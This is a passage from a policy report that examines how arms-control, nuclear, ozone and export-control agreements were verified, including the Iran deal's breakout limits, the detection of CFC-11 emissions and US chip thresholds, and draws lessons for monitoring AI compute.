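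SALT I also fits the argument well. Coe and Vaynman compare it with a similar proposal from 1964 to freeze American and Soviet missile forces, which failed because it would have required inspections. By 1972, satellites could count launchers reliably, and the two countries agreed to limit them. Satellites could not count the warheads on each missile, which helps explain why the agreement left warheads out, although the United States also had another reason to leave them out because it led in the technology.

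The test bans fit Coe and Vaynman's argument less well. The 1963 treaty banned the tests that other countries could detect from outside, as the argument predicts. But a complete ban did not follow when seismologists reached the detection capability that the United States had wanted. Coe and Vaynman could reply that American military leaders thought even small hidden tests were valuable, so the United States would have needed a higher detection rate. Many officials also wanted to keep testing American weapons, however well they could monitor the Soviet Union. The argument explains why a state that wants a limit may fail to get one, but it is less useful for understanding states that don't want one.

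In the INF negotiations, both sides decided within a few years that inspections were less dangerous than they had thought. The factory scanner explains part of this change because it revealed less. But the Soviet leadership had also changed, and the new leaders had concluded that their generals mainly wanted to hide waste and incompetence, even though the facts about Soviet forces were hardly different. If the danger of openness depends so much on who is judging it, the theory is hard to test before an agreement exists. Daley nevertheless expects the same conflict between proof and secrecy in any monitoring of AI training.

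When Putin suspended New START in 2023, he made a version of this argument, saying Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while the United States and its NATO allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine. His concern about security had some basis, because Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian bomber base in December 2022. But Russia probably suspended the treaty more to put pressure on Washington over Ukraine than to protect secrets that inspections would have revealed. The United States already knew where Russia's bases and silos were, and the inspectors counted covered objects on one missile at a time. Russia also stopped sending data, which it could have continued without admitting inspectors.

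## The Iran nuclear deal, 2013 to 2026

Iran, like Russia, now says it cannot admit inspectors while their findings might help an enemy. The enemies it means have already bombed its nuclear sites. Ten years before the first attack, Iran had accepted unusually thorough inspections and tight limits on its nuclear programme. In return, Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the EU agreed to lift many of the sanctions that had cut its oil sales and its access to foreign banks.

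The limits mainly concerned enrichment. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier atoms. The same machines can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, so the negotiators limited how many Iran could run and how much uranium it could keep.

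### An interim deal and a full deal

Under the interim deal of November 2013, Iran stopped enriching above 5% and agreed to dilute or convert its uranium enriched to nearly 20%. The other governments eased some sanctions and released $4.2 billion of frozen oil revenue in eight instalments, two of which depended on progress with the dilution. The Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action* describes these in its preamble as initial measures leading to a final step. The parties extended the six-month deal until they agreed on that step, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), on 14 July 2015.

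Iran had to make its largest concessions before it received most of the new sanctions relief. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) certified on 16 January 2016 that Iran had eliminated 98% of its uranium stockpile, removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and destroyed the core of its Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium. The other governments lifted or waived their nuclear-related sanctions the same day.

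Most of the limits run from that date, according to *Nuclear-related measures*, the deal's technical annex as published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). *Overview of the Iran Deal*, from Senator Manchin's office, gives the main figures for enrichment.

| | Before | Under the deal | Due to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | about 19,000 | 6,104, of which about 5,000 could enrich uranium | January 2026 |
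| Stockpile of enriched uranium | about 10,000 kg | 300 kg | January 2031 |
| Enrichment level | nearly 20% until the interim deal | 3.67% | January 2031 |
| Underground plant at Fordow | enriching | no enrichment | January 2031 |

The American commitments that were hardest to reverse came last. The United States first suspended sanctions by waiver, which a president could undo with a signature. The administration was not due to ask Congress to repeal the sanctions until October 2023, when Iran would also seek its parliament's approval for wider inspections. The deal broke down before either government reached that stage.

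### How the limits added up to a year

Iran's breakout time was the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building the bomb would take longer. Before the deal, American officials estimated the breakout time at two to three months. They wanted at least a year, so that other governments could respond with sanctions or force. Gan expects the same kind of response window to shrink during a pause in AI development.

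Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units:

work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x ÷ (1 − x)]

F, P and W are the masses of the starting material, the product and the waste, and f, p and w are their shares of uranium-235. A bomb needs about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235. Producing 1 kg of this from natural uranium takes about 193 separative work units if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235.

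The 300 kg limit applied to uranium gas, and that much gas contains about 203 kg of uranium. Enriching this uranium further from 3.67% would yield nearly 7 kg of weapons-grade uranium and take about 360 units of enrichment work. The other 21 kg would have to come from natural uranium, which would take roughly 4,060 units. The 5,060 centrifuges Iran could use, each doing about 0.9 units a year, would need almost 12 months to do the total of 4,420 units.

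| Change to the limits | Work needed for one bomb | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,420 units | about 12 months |
| Iran runs 19,000 centrifuges | 4,420 units | about 3 months |
| Iran keeps a large stockpile at 3.67% | 1,470 units | about 4 months |
| Iran keeps 300 kg of gas, but at 20% | 215 units | about 2½ weeks |

Each limit depended on the others. The level of enrichment mattered most because about nine-tenths of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade goes into reaching 20%. These figures ignore the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges and the possibility that Iran would reinstall some of those in storage.

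The one-year breakout time was temporary, because Iran could install more efficient centrifuges once the limits on them began to expire. President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that breakout time might fall almost to zero by about the deal's thirteenth year. Supporters hoped that Iran would have less interest in a bomb by then, while opponents expected it to wait and then enrich uranium on an industrial scale with international approval.

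### Monitoring from the mine to the centrifuge

The breakout calculation assumes that Iran would use plants inspectors knew about. A secret plant would need its own uranium and centrifuges, so the deal extended monitoring to the supply of both. For 25 years, the IAEA was to track uranium ore concentrate, the powder mills make from mined ore. For 20 years, it was also to monitor the production of rotor tubes and bellows, the spinning parts of a centrifuge. If workshops had made 100 rotors and inspectors found 60 in machines and 30 in storage, Iran would have to explain the other 10.

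At the enrichment plants, the IAEA used cameras, meters that continuously measured the enrichment level, and electronic seals that recorded whether anyone had opened them. Inspectors could visit the main plant at Natanz every day. Iran also began to apply the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA access to places where a country has not declared any nuclear material.

Iran could buy foreign equipment with nuclear uses only through a procurement channel. The exporting country sent each proposed sale to the UN Security Council, and a working group of the deal's members reviewed it, normally within 20 working days. A purchase outside the channel was therefore a violation, whatever Iran meant to do with the equipment.

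When the IAEA requested access to a suspicious site that Iran had not declared, the deal gave Iran and the agency 14 days to agree on access or another way to answer the agency's questions. If they failed, the eight members of the Joint Commission (the seven governments in the deal and the EU) had 7 days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had 3 days to do it. Five votes were enough, so the United States and the Europeans could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

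Critics thought 24 days would give Iran time to remove evidence. Iran could have removed computers or small machines in that time, but uranium leaves microscopic particles that are hard to clean up. In 2019, inspectors found such particles at a warehouse in Turquzabad, near Tehran, that Iran had already emptied.

### Compliance and disappointment, 2016 to 2018

The IAEA's quarterly reports up to the American withdrawal in May 2018 showed Iran keeping to the main limits. In 2016 Iran's stock of heavy water, a liquid used in some reactors, twice slightly exceeded the 130 tonnes given in the deal as its estimated need, and Iran shipped the excess abroad. The Trump administration certified Iran's compliance to Congress twice in 2017. It refused to certify the deal again that October, saying that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to Iran's concessions.

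Iran complained that it had received too little. Its oil exports roughly doubled, but the United States still barred most American firms from trading with it and kept other sanctions over terrorism, human rights and missiles. Many large banks refused to handle payments for trade with Iran, even when European law allowed the sale, because they risked American penalties. For example, a bank might earn only €50,000 for handling the payment when a German company sold Iran €10 million of machinery. If the buyer turned out to belong to the Revolutionary Guards, a military force under American sanctions, the bank could face an enormous fine or lose its access to dollars.

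American officials replied that the deal had never covered these sanctions, and sent the secretary of state, John Kerry, to reassure European bankers. They were right about the text, but Iran could point to another passage in which the United States promised not to undermine the return of normal trade. An American law of December 2015 made this worse by ending visa-free travel to the United States for most Europeans who had recently visited Iran.

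The United States, for its part, complained that the deal left out Iran's ballistic missile tests and its support for armed groups in the region, both of which continued. In the deal's preface, the parties said they expected it to contribute to regional peace (The Iran Primer, *The Final Deal*, 2015), but the agreement limited neither activity. The Security Council resolution that endorsed it only "called upon" Iran not to work on missiles designed to be capable of carrying nuclear weapons, and Iran said its missiles were not designed for that purpose.

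### The United States leaves and Iran responds in steps

President Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored all the sanctions by November. The European governments stayed and created a company to handle trade with Iran without dollars, but it completed only one transaction. By late 2019, Iran's oil exports had fallen by more than three-quarters.

Iran kept to the limits for another year, then announced that it would abandon some of them every 60 days until it received relief. In July 2019 it exceeded first the stockpile limit and then the enrichment limit. It dropped its limits on centrifuge research in September, resumed enrichment at Fordow in November and gave up the last limit on the number of centrifuges in January 2020. Iran cited a clause that let a party stop meeting its commitments if others failed to meet theirs, and said it could reverse the steps quickly. The IAEA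 confirmed the breaches as they happened, which suited Iran because it wanted the Europeans to notice them.

Later steps were more dangerous and harder to reverse. After the assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament required the government to enrich uranium to 20% and reduce inspections. Both measures took effect in early 2021. In April, after sabotage at Natanz, Iran began enriching to 60%. Starting with uranium at that level, the 5,060 old centrifuges in the earlier calculation could produce enough material for a bomb in about five days.

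From February 2021 the IAEA's cameras kept recording in Iran's centrifuge workshops, but Iran held the recordings and promised to release them only if the deal was revived. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other monitoring equipment after the agency's board criticised it over undeclared sites. The IAEA (2025) says that it then lost its unbroken record since the last count, or "continuity of knowledge", for centrifuges and their parts, heavy water and ore concentrate, and could not restore it. Even if inspectors returned and counted every centrifuge Iran showed them, they could not tell how many it had built in the meantime.

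### Snapback

The deal's negotiators expected Russia or China to veto new sanctions on Iran, so they made the old ones return by default. *UNSC Res 2231* (2015) let any party report a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The United States, Britain or France could veto that vote. This mechanism, known as snapback, was a poor response to a small breach because it would take away everything Iran had gained at the UN. No party could use it to withdraw only part of the relief, and Iran had said in advance that it would stop keeping its own promises if the sanctions returned.

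The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020. It had left the deal, but argued that it could still act because the Security Council resolution named it as a participant. Almost every other council member rejected this reading. Britain, France and Germany waited until 28 August 2025 to trigger snapback, seven weeks before their right to do so expired. By then the IAEA's board had found Iran in non-compliance, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites during a 12-day war in June. The vote to continue the sanctions relief failed, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

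The older resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment, a much stricter rule than the 3.67% limit. But the IAEA had stopped its inspections when the June attacks began and then withdrawn its inspectors for their safety, and Iran had suspended cooperation by law in July. On 9 September, the two sides signed a plan in Cairo for the inspectors' return, but it collapsed after snapback, as penalties for poor cooperation again led Iran to cooperate less. According to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iran had already declared the plan void before formally ending it on 20 November, the day the agency's board adopted a critical resolution.

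### What inspectors can see after the war of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* relies on officials who said Iran had offered to pause enrichment for several years, then make fuel for research reactors without building up a stock of enriched gas. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

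The American and Iranian presidents attempted another phased agreement in a memorandum they signed on 17 June. The two countries would stop fighting at once and negotiate a nuclear deal within 60 days. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, and the United States would end all types of sanctions, including those it had kept in 2015. *Vance says Iran agrees to nuclear inspections, as under Obama deal*, by Arnsdorf and DeYoung, reports the American vice president's claim that Iran had accepted inspections. Iran denied making any new commitment, according to ČT24's *Írán podle USA souhlasil s jadernými inspekcemi. Teherán to popírá*.

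The ceasefire broke down within two weeks over attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz. On 4 December Iran was still keeping the strait closed and the United States was blockading Iranian ports. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that Iran called its seven conditions non-negotiable and that Trump no longer thought a deal necessary.

The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stockpile, for 13 June 2025, included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). That is enough for as many as ten bombs, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The agency does not know where this uranium is now, how many centrifuges Iran has, or exactly where Iran put a newly declared enrichment plant. Satellite images showed regular traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some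 of the uranium, but not what the vehicles carried.

Inspectors visited most of the undamaged sites between the two wars. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that since the second war began, they have seen only the Bushehr power plant, most recently in September, when the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council. Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reports that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October that he had no evidence of repairs at the damaged sites. This is reassuring about the known plants but is weak evidence about whether there is a small workshop elsewhere.

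Iran argues that its enemies could use inspection data to choose new targets, according to ABNA's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, an Iranian account. This argument is stronger than Russia's, because revealing where the surviving uranium is could well lead to an attack on it. It is weaker for sites such as Natanz, whose location has been public for years. The EEAS says no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning to any of the sites.

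### Why good detection did not save the deal

Inspectors gave the parties reliable information in the deal's first years, but this did not keep them in it. The United States left while the IAEA was reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran itself announced its main breaches. Detection can deter a government that wants to cheat secretly and fears the consequences, but neither government was in that position.

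Trump criticized the deal's narrow scope and its end dates. He argued that sanctions relief helped pay for missiles and armed groups while Iran waited for the limits to expire. The deal's supporters answer that a broader deal was not available, and that leaving this one ended the nuclear limits years early without gaining any limits on missiles.

Others put more weight on American politics. President Obama could not have won the two-thirds Senate majority a treaty needs, so he made the deal on his own authority, and his successor could end it the same way. During the 2021 and 2022 talks on reviving the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw, which President Biden could not give.

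The order of concessions also made it easier for the United States to leave. By 2018 Iran had shipped out its uranium and destroyed the reactor core, while the United States could restore its sanctions within months. The deal's designers had planned for Iran's strongest response, enriching more uranium, to take at least a year to become a serious threat. This resembles the earlier two-stage example, in which a party gains most by stopping after its partner has made a concession. The order of concessions cannot fully explain the US withdrawal, however, because the European governments had the same protection and stayed in the deal.

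Israeli officials and many American critics say Iran never gave up its aim of building a bomb. They point to the archive of past weapons work that Israel took from Tehran in 2018, and to the uranium traces at undeclared sites. But American intelligence agencies still judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon, and Iran had kept the main limits for a year after the United States left. American politics and how little the United States stood to lose by leaving explain the withdrawal better than any Iranian breach. It is much less certain that Iran would have kept the limits until 2031, because it had kept them for only three and a half of the fifteen years.

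## The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol has lasted far longer than the Iran deal, and Finke reports that no country has withdrawn from it. The treaty limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

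The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to research but required no cuts. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which made cuts mandatory. It later became the first treaty that every country had ratified, according to *Achievements in Stratospheric Ozone Protection* (2012), a progress report from the UN Environment Programme. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the world has now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

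### Limits that governments could tighten

At first, developed countries only had to bring CFCs 20% below their 1986 level by 1994 and 50% below it by 1998, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC production and consumption by 2000 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones, according to NOAA, the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere. NOAA also reports that in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries from 2000 to 1996. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex A* gives the resulting schedule.

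| | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | Average of 1995–97 |
| Freeze at the baseline | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| Cuts on the way | 75% from January 1994 | 50% from January 2005, 85% from January 2007 |
| Complete end, except for essential uses | January 1996 | January 2010 |

The parties could move this fast because panels of scientists and engineers reported to them regularly. In 1989 Mostafa Tolba, who ran UNEP, proposed ending CFC production by the end of the century. The Ozone Secretariat's *Final Report* from that year's talks shows that he relied on the panels' findings about the damage and whether it was feasible to stop it.

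The treaty also made its limits easy to tighten. The parties can "adjust" the limit on a chemical the treaty already covers by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. An adjustment binds every party after six months, without further ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it, as International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* explains. The parties have mostly used adjustments to lower limits, whereas the naval treaties' escalator clauses let governments raise them. For example, SARDC's *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures* gives 2040 as the deadline for developing countries to phase out hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a milder replacement for CFCs. A later adjustment brought most of that phase-out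 forward to 2030.

### Time and money for developing countries

Developing countries that used little CFC per person could apply each limit ten years later than developed countries. The gap was exactly ten years for the freeze, but it grew to 14 years for the complete phase-out because only the developed countries' deadline was moved earlier.

The delay also gave developing countries a reason to increase their CFC use temporarily, because their limits were based on their use in 1995–97. A country whose use rose from 1,000 tonnes in 1990 to 2,000 tonnes a year by 1995–97 would have had to freeze at about 2,000 tonnes.

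The Multilateral Fund, which developed countries finance, pays the extra cost of conversion. If a refrigerator factory needs $1 million of new equipment to use a different coolant, the fund can cover it. The fund reports budgets of $160 million for 1991–1993, $510 million for the next three years, and $965 million for 2024–2026. By 2025 it had approved about $4.5 billion, and its projects had phased out 510,094 tonnes of chemicals, weighted by the harm each does to ozone (Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*). That is roughly $8,800 a tonne, which overstates the cost because some of the money went to gases that do not affect ozone. The fund acts as a completion reward, like the one in the earlier two-stage example.

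The financial reward is now shrinking. The treaty's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, which is 41% to 57% of the estimated need. Only $360 million of that is new money, allAfrica reports.

### The price of staying outside

A treaty that restricts only its members gives companies a reason to move factories to other countries. Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* sets out the trade restrictions that the Montreal Protocol uses to address this. Members had to ban CFC imports from non-members starting in 1990 and CFC exports to them starting in 1993. They also drew up a list of products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and members that did not formally object to the list agreed to stop importing those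 products from non-members.

If a country outside the treaty made a million refrigerators a year and sold 600,000 of them to members, the trade bans would end those sales. The country would also have to make its own CFCs, because the largest producers were all members. Each country that joined closed another market to those still outside. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and appliances, stayed out in 1987 but joined in 1992, probably in part because of the bans. A non-member could avoid the bans by submitting data to prove that it was following the treaty's rules.

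The treaty also asked the parties to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them. Electronics factories, for instance, cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, which left no trace on the finished board. The parties decided in 1993 that such a ban was not feasible, because customs officers would have had nothing to test for.

Each country's limit applies to consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. This gave smugglers an opportunity in the mid-1990s, when CFCs were scarce in rich countries but still legal to make in poorer ones. In 1997 the parties agreed to require licences for imports and exports. WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol* describes this system. If the exporting country's licences show 100 tonnes shipped and the importing country records 60, officials know 40 tonnes are missing. But licences don't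 help detect a chemical that a factory makes secretly and sells locally.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Some production of CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam, seems to have gone unreported. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, measured the gas at remote stations around the world and found more than reported production would explain. Its concentration fell by about 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 0.4% a year in 2015–2017.

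Scientists can calculate CFC-11 emissions from how slowly the amount in the atmosphere falls. The atmosphere held roughly 5.3 million tonnes, and about one part in 57.5, or 92,000 tonnes, breaks down each year. Without any emissions, the total would have fallen by that much. If it fell by only 25,000 tonnes, emissions that year must have been 67,000 tonnes.

Montzka and colleagues estimated that CFC-11 emissions averaged 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 and 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year. These estimates depend on how fast CFC-11 breaks down, which is uncertain. If winds carry less of it up to the stratosphere, less breaks down, and the concentration falls more slowly even without new emissions. Their climate models suggested that changes in the winds could account for up to half of the apparent increase.

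The winds could not explain all of it, though. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50%, as it would if factories in the north were releasing more. After 2012, the autumn air that brought industrial pollution from eastern Asia to Mauna Loa in Hawaii also carried extra CFC-11. Leaks from old foam could account for the measurements only if the leakage rate had doubled in 15 years, which Montzka and colleagues considered improbable. They concluded that someone was making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

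A year later, measurements from stations much nearer the source traced part of the increase to eastern China. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) combined frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with models of how air moves. It found that emissions from eastern China were 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The study could not locate the rest because too few other regions had suitable stations. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had investigated on the ground in 2018 and found widespread illegal use among Chinese foam makers (*New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*). The Multilateral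 Fund had earlier paid for that industry to give up CFC-11.

Global emissions then fell quickly, to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, which was 18,000 (±6,000) tonnes less than in 2018. Emissions from eastern China were back below their 2008–2012 level. Scientists had published their finding about five years after the increase began, and emissions returned to their old level little more than a year later.

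Publication may not fully explain the fall in CFC-11 emissions. Emissions of two related chemicals in eastern China declined a year or two earlier, which suggests that some producers were already cutting back in 2017 and early 2018. China announced tougher enforcement and inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019, but inspectors found far less production than the air measurements implied.

The correction was also incomplete, because foam holds most of its CFC-11 for decades. Estimates of the extra CFC-11 now in walls and appliances range from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes. It will leak out slowly, but because production stopped in time, it should delay the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

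The parties imposed no penalty on China. The treaty lets them suspend a member's rights, but they have usually combined pressure with help. When Russia said in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFCs, the other parties restricted its exports and foreign donors paid to close its plants. The plants stopped production in 2000. After the CFC-11 case, the parties took steps to measure the air in more regions, according to the University of Bristol, whose scientists worked on the research.

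### Substitutes that warm the climate

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs first with HCFCs and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not harm the ozone layer. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Unlike the substitution of cruisers for battleships, the switch to HFCs removed the danger that the treaty addressed, but it caused another harm that the treaty did not yet cover.

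CFCs also warm the climate, so replacing them still brought a climate benefit at first. Over a century, a kilogram of CFC-12, a common coolant, traps about as much heat as 10,900 kg of carbon dioxide, and a kilogram of its usual replacement, HFC-134a, about as much as 1,430 kg. Replacing one with the other therefore cancelled 13% of the climate benefit of giving up CFC-12 (the fraction introduced earlier). If coolant use then grew fivefold as more people bought air conditioners, that share would rise to 66%.

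The parties agreed to limit HFCs in the Kigali Amendment of October 2016, more than 20 years after these gases came into wide use. The amendment aims to cut them by at least 80% by 2047. Countries count HFCs by their warming effect, so a company gains nothing by switching to a smaller quantity of another gas with the same total effect.

Almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Of the Protocol's 198 parties, 176 have ratified the amendment. The other 22, including Iran, Iraq and Qatar, still lose little by staying out because the bans on trading HFCs with non-members do not start until 2033.

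### A by-product that exceeds the reports

HFC-23 is harder to control than other HFCs because factories produce it unintentionally when they make HCFC-22. It warms the climate more than 14,000 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide (Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*). The Kigali Amendment requires countries to destroy it as far as practicable, but factories have to pay to incinerate it and can vent it for free. Licences don't help because very little HFC-23 is sold.

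Air measurements indicate that global HFC-23 emissions in 2018 were about 16,000 tonnes, compared with the roughly 2,400 tonnes implied by national reports. The difference has the same warming effect as about 190 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. This discrepancy was among the more contentious subjects at the parties' meeting in November 2025, according to IISD, a research institute that follows the talks. The parties adopted decisions on HFC-23 and on regional air monitoring (Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025)), but the discrepancy was still a concern when they met in Kigali a year later.

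Part of the problem is that the treaty does not count feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products. Much of the world's HCFC-22 is used this way to make plastics such as Teflon. A country can therefore end its ordinary use of HCFC-22 while its factories keep making the chemical, along with HFC-23. The parties discussed feedstocks in 2025 and postponed a decision (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025)).

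### How AI compute compares

A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter, so governments had few factories to watch. These companies were also well placed to develop the replacements, and a ban on CFCs gave them a market for those. Some observers therefore doubt how much the treaty itself achieved, and the United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. But companies had little reason to switch while competitors could keep selling the cheaper product, and the illegal foam makers in China still had that incentive decades later.

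Advanced AI chips come from even fewer factories than ozone-depleting chemicals did, but compute has no harmless substitute. A refrigerator works about as well with a coolant that doesn't damage the ozone layer. Better algorithms can make up for missing chips, but an equally capable model poses the same danger.

The largest difference between the Protocol and an AI agreement is in what can be measured. CFC-11 spreads through air that every country shares, so scientists in Hawaii and South Korea could detect a breach without China's permission and without learning any factory's secrets. They measured every country's emissions combined, so they could tell that the declarations were wrong before they knew who was responsible. A training run leaves no comparable trace. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. The closest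 equivalent would be to compare the number of chips factories have shipped with the number owners declare, which could reveal missing chips but not how they were used.

Finke contrasts the slow, roughly linear depletion of ozone with the fast, exponential development of AI. Five years of illegal CFC-11 production did little lasting damage, but five years of secret training could produce several generations of models. His two-stage agreement is modelled on the Vienna Convention, but for this reason it would impose limits from the start.

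Other parts of the Protocol would transfer more easily. Negotiators could write a similar adjustment procedure for a compute limit, and members could refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement. That refusal might hurt nonmembers more than the ban on CFC sales did, because far fewer countries can make advanced chips than can build a chemical plant. Banning the products of forbidden training would be harder. An AI model's answer doesn't reliably show how much compute was used to train the model, just as a circuit board didn't reliably show whether a factory had cleaned it with CFC-113.

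## US limits on advanced chips and rented computing power, 2022 to 2026

The only large attempt so far to limit AI compute is a set of US export controls aimed mainly at China. China never agreed to them, and US allies have joined only in part. For example, Japan and the Netherlands restrict exports of machines that make advanced chips.

A Chinese company that gets around the controls breaks no promise to the United States, though its suppliers may break American law. China also has no reason to help anyone check compliance. An agreement might therefore work better than these controls have, but it would face many of the same technical problems.

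### Chips designed to fall below the limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, set the first limits in October 2022 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

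BIS now calls this measure of speed total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review (2026) defines it as twice a chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, times the bit length of the numbers. Each step counts as two operations, so the formula amounts to:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a TPP of 4,992, and exchanges data at exactly 600 GB/s, so it needed a licence. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 GB/s. It later offered them the H800, a version of the more powerful H100 that also had slower data exchange.

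Slow links are a handicap when thousands of chips train one model together, because the chips constantly exchange results. Engineers can partly compensate by arranging the work so the chips communicate less. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap in October 2023 with a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It replaced the test of link speed with one of performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains, and extended licensing to 43 countries to discourage shipments through third countries. Performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres, makes it harder to avoid the limit by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones.

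Under the new rule, every data centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800, needed a licence. A lower band covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just outside both parts of the band, with a TPP of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gave it a density of 2.9.

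| Nvidia chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Restricted since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | Free until late 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | Free until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Free until April 2025, then by licence |
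| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Eligible for case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

The 2023 rule did not limit memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory. Bandwidth matters most when a model is answering users, because the chip must read the model's weights again for each word or part of a word it produces. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes and the chip serves one user, an H100 can read them about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times, so the H20 answers faster despite having only 15% of the H100's TPP. The H20 is much weaker for training, where arithmetic matters more.

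In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). Chinese companies need this memory to make their own AI chips. The H20 stayed on sale because its memory was already part of the finished product.

### How the government loosened its own limits

Until 2025, the controls lost force mainly because Nvidia designed chips to comply with them. After that, US government decisions mattered more. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

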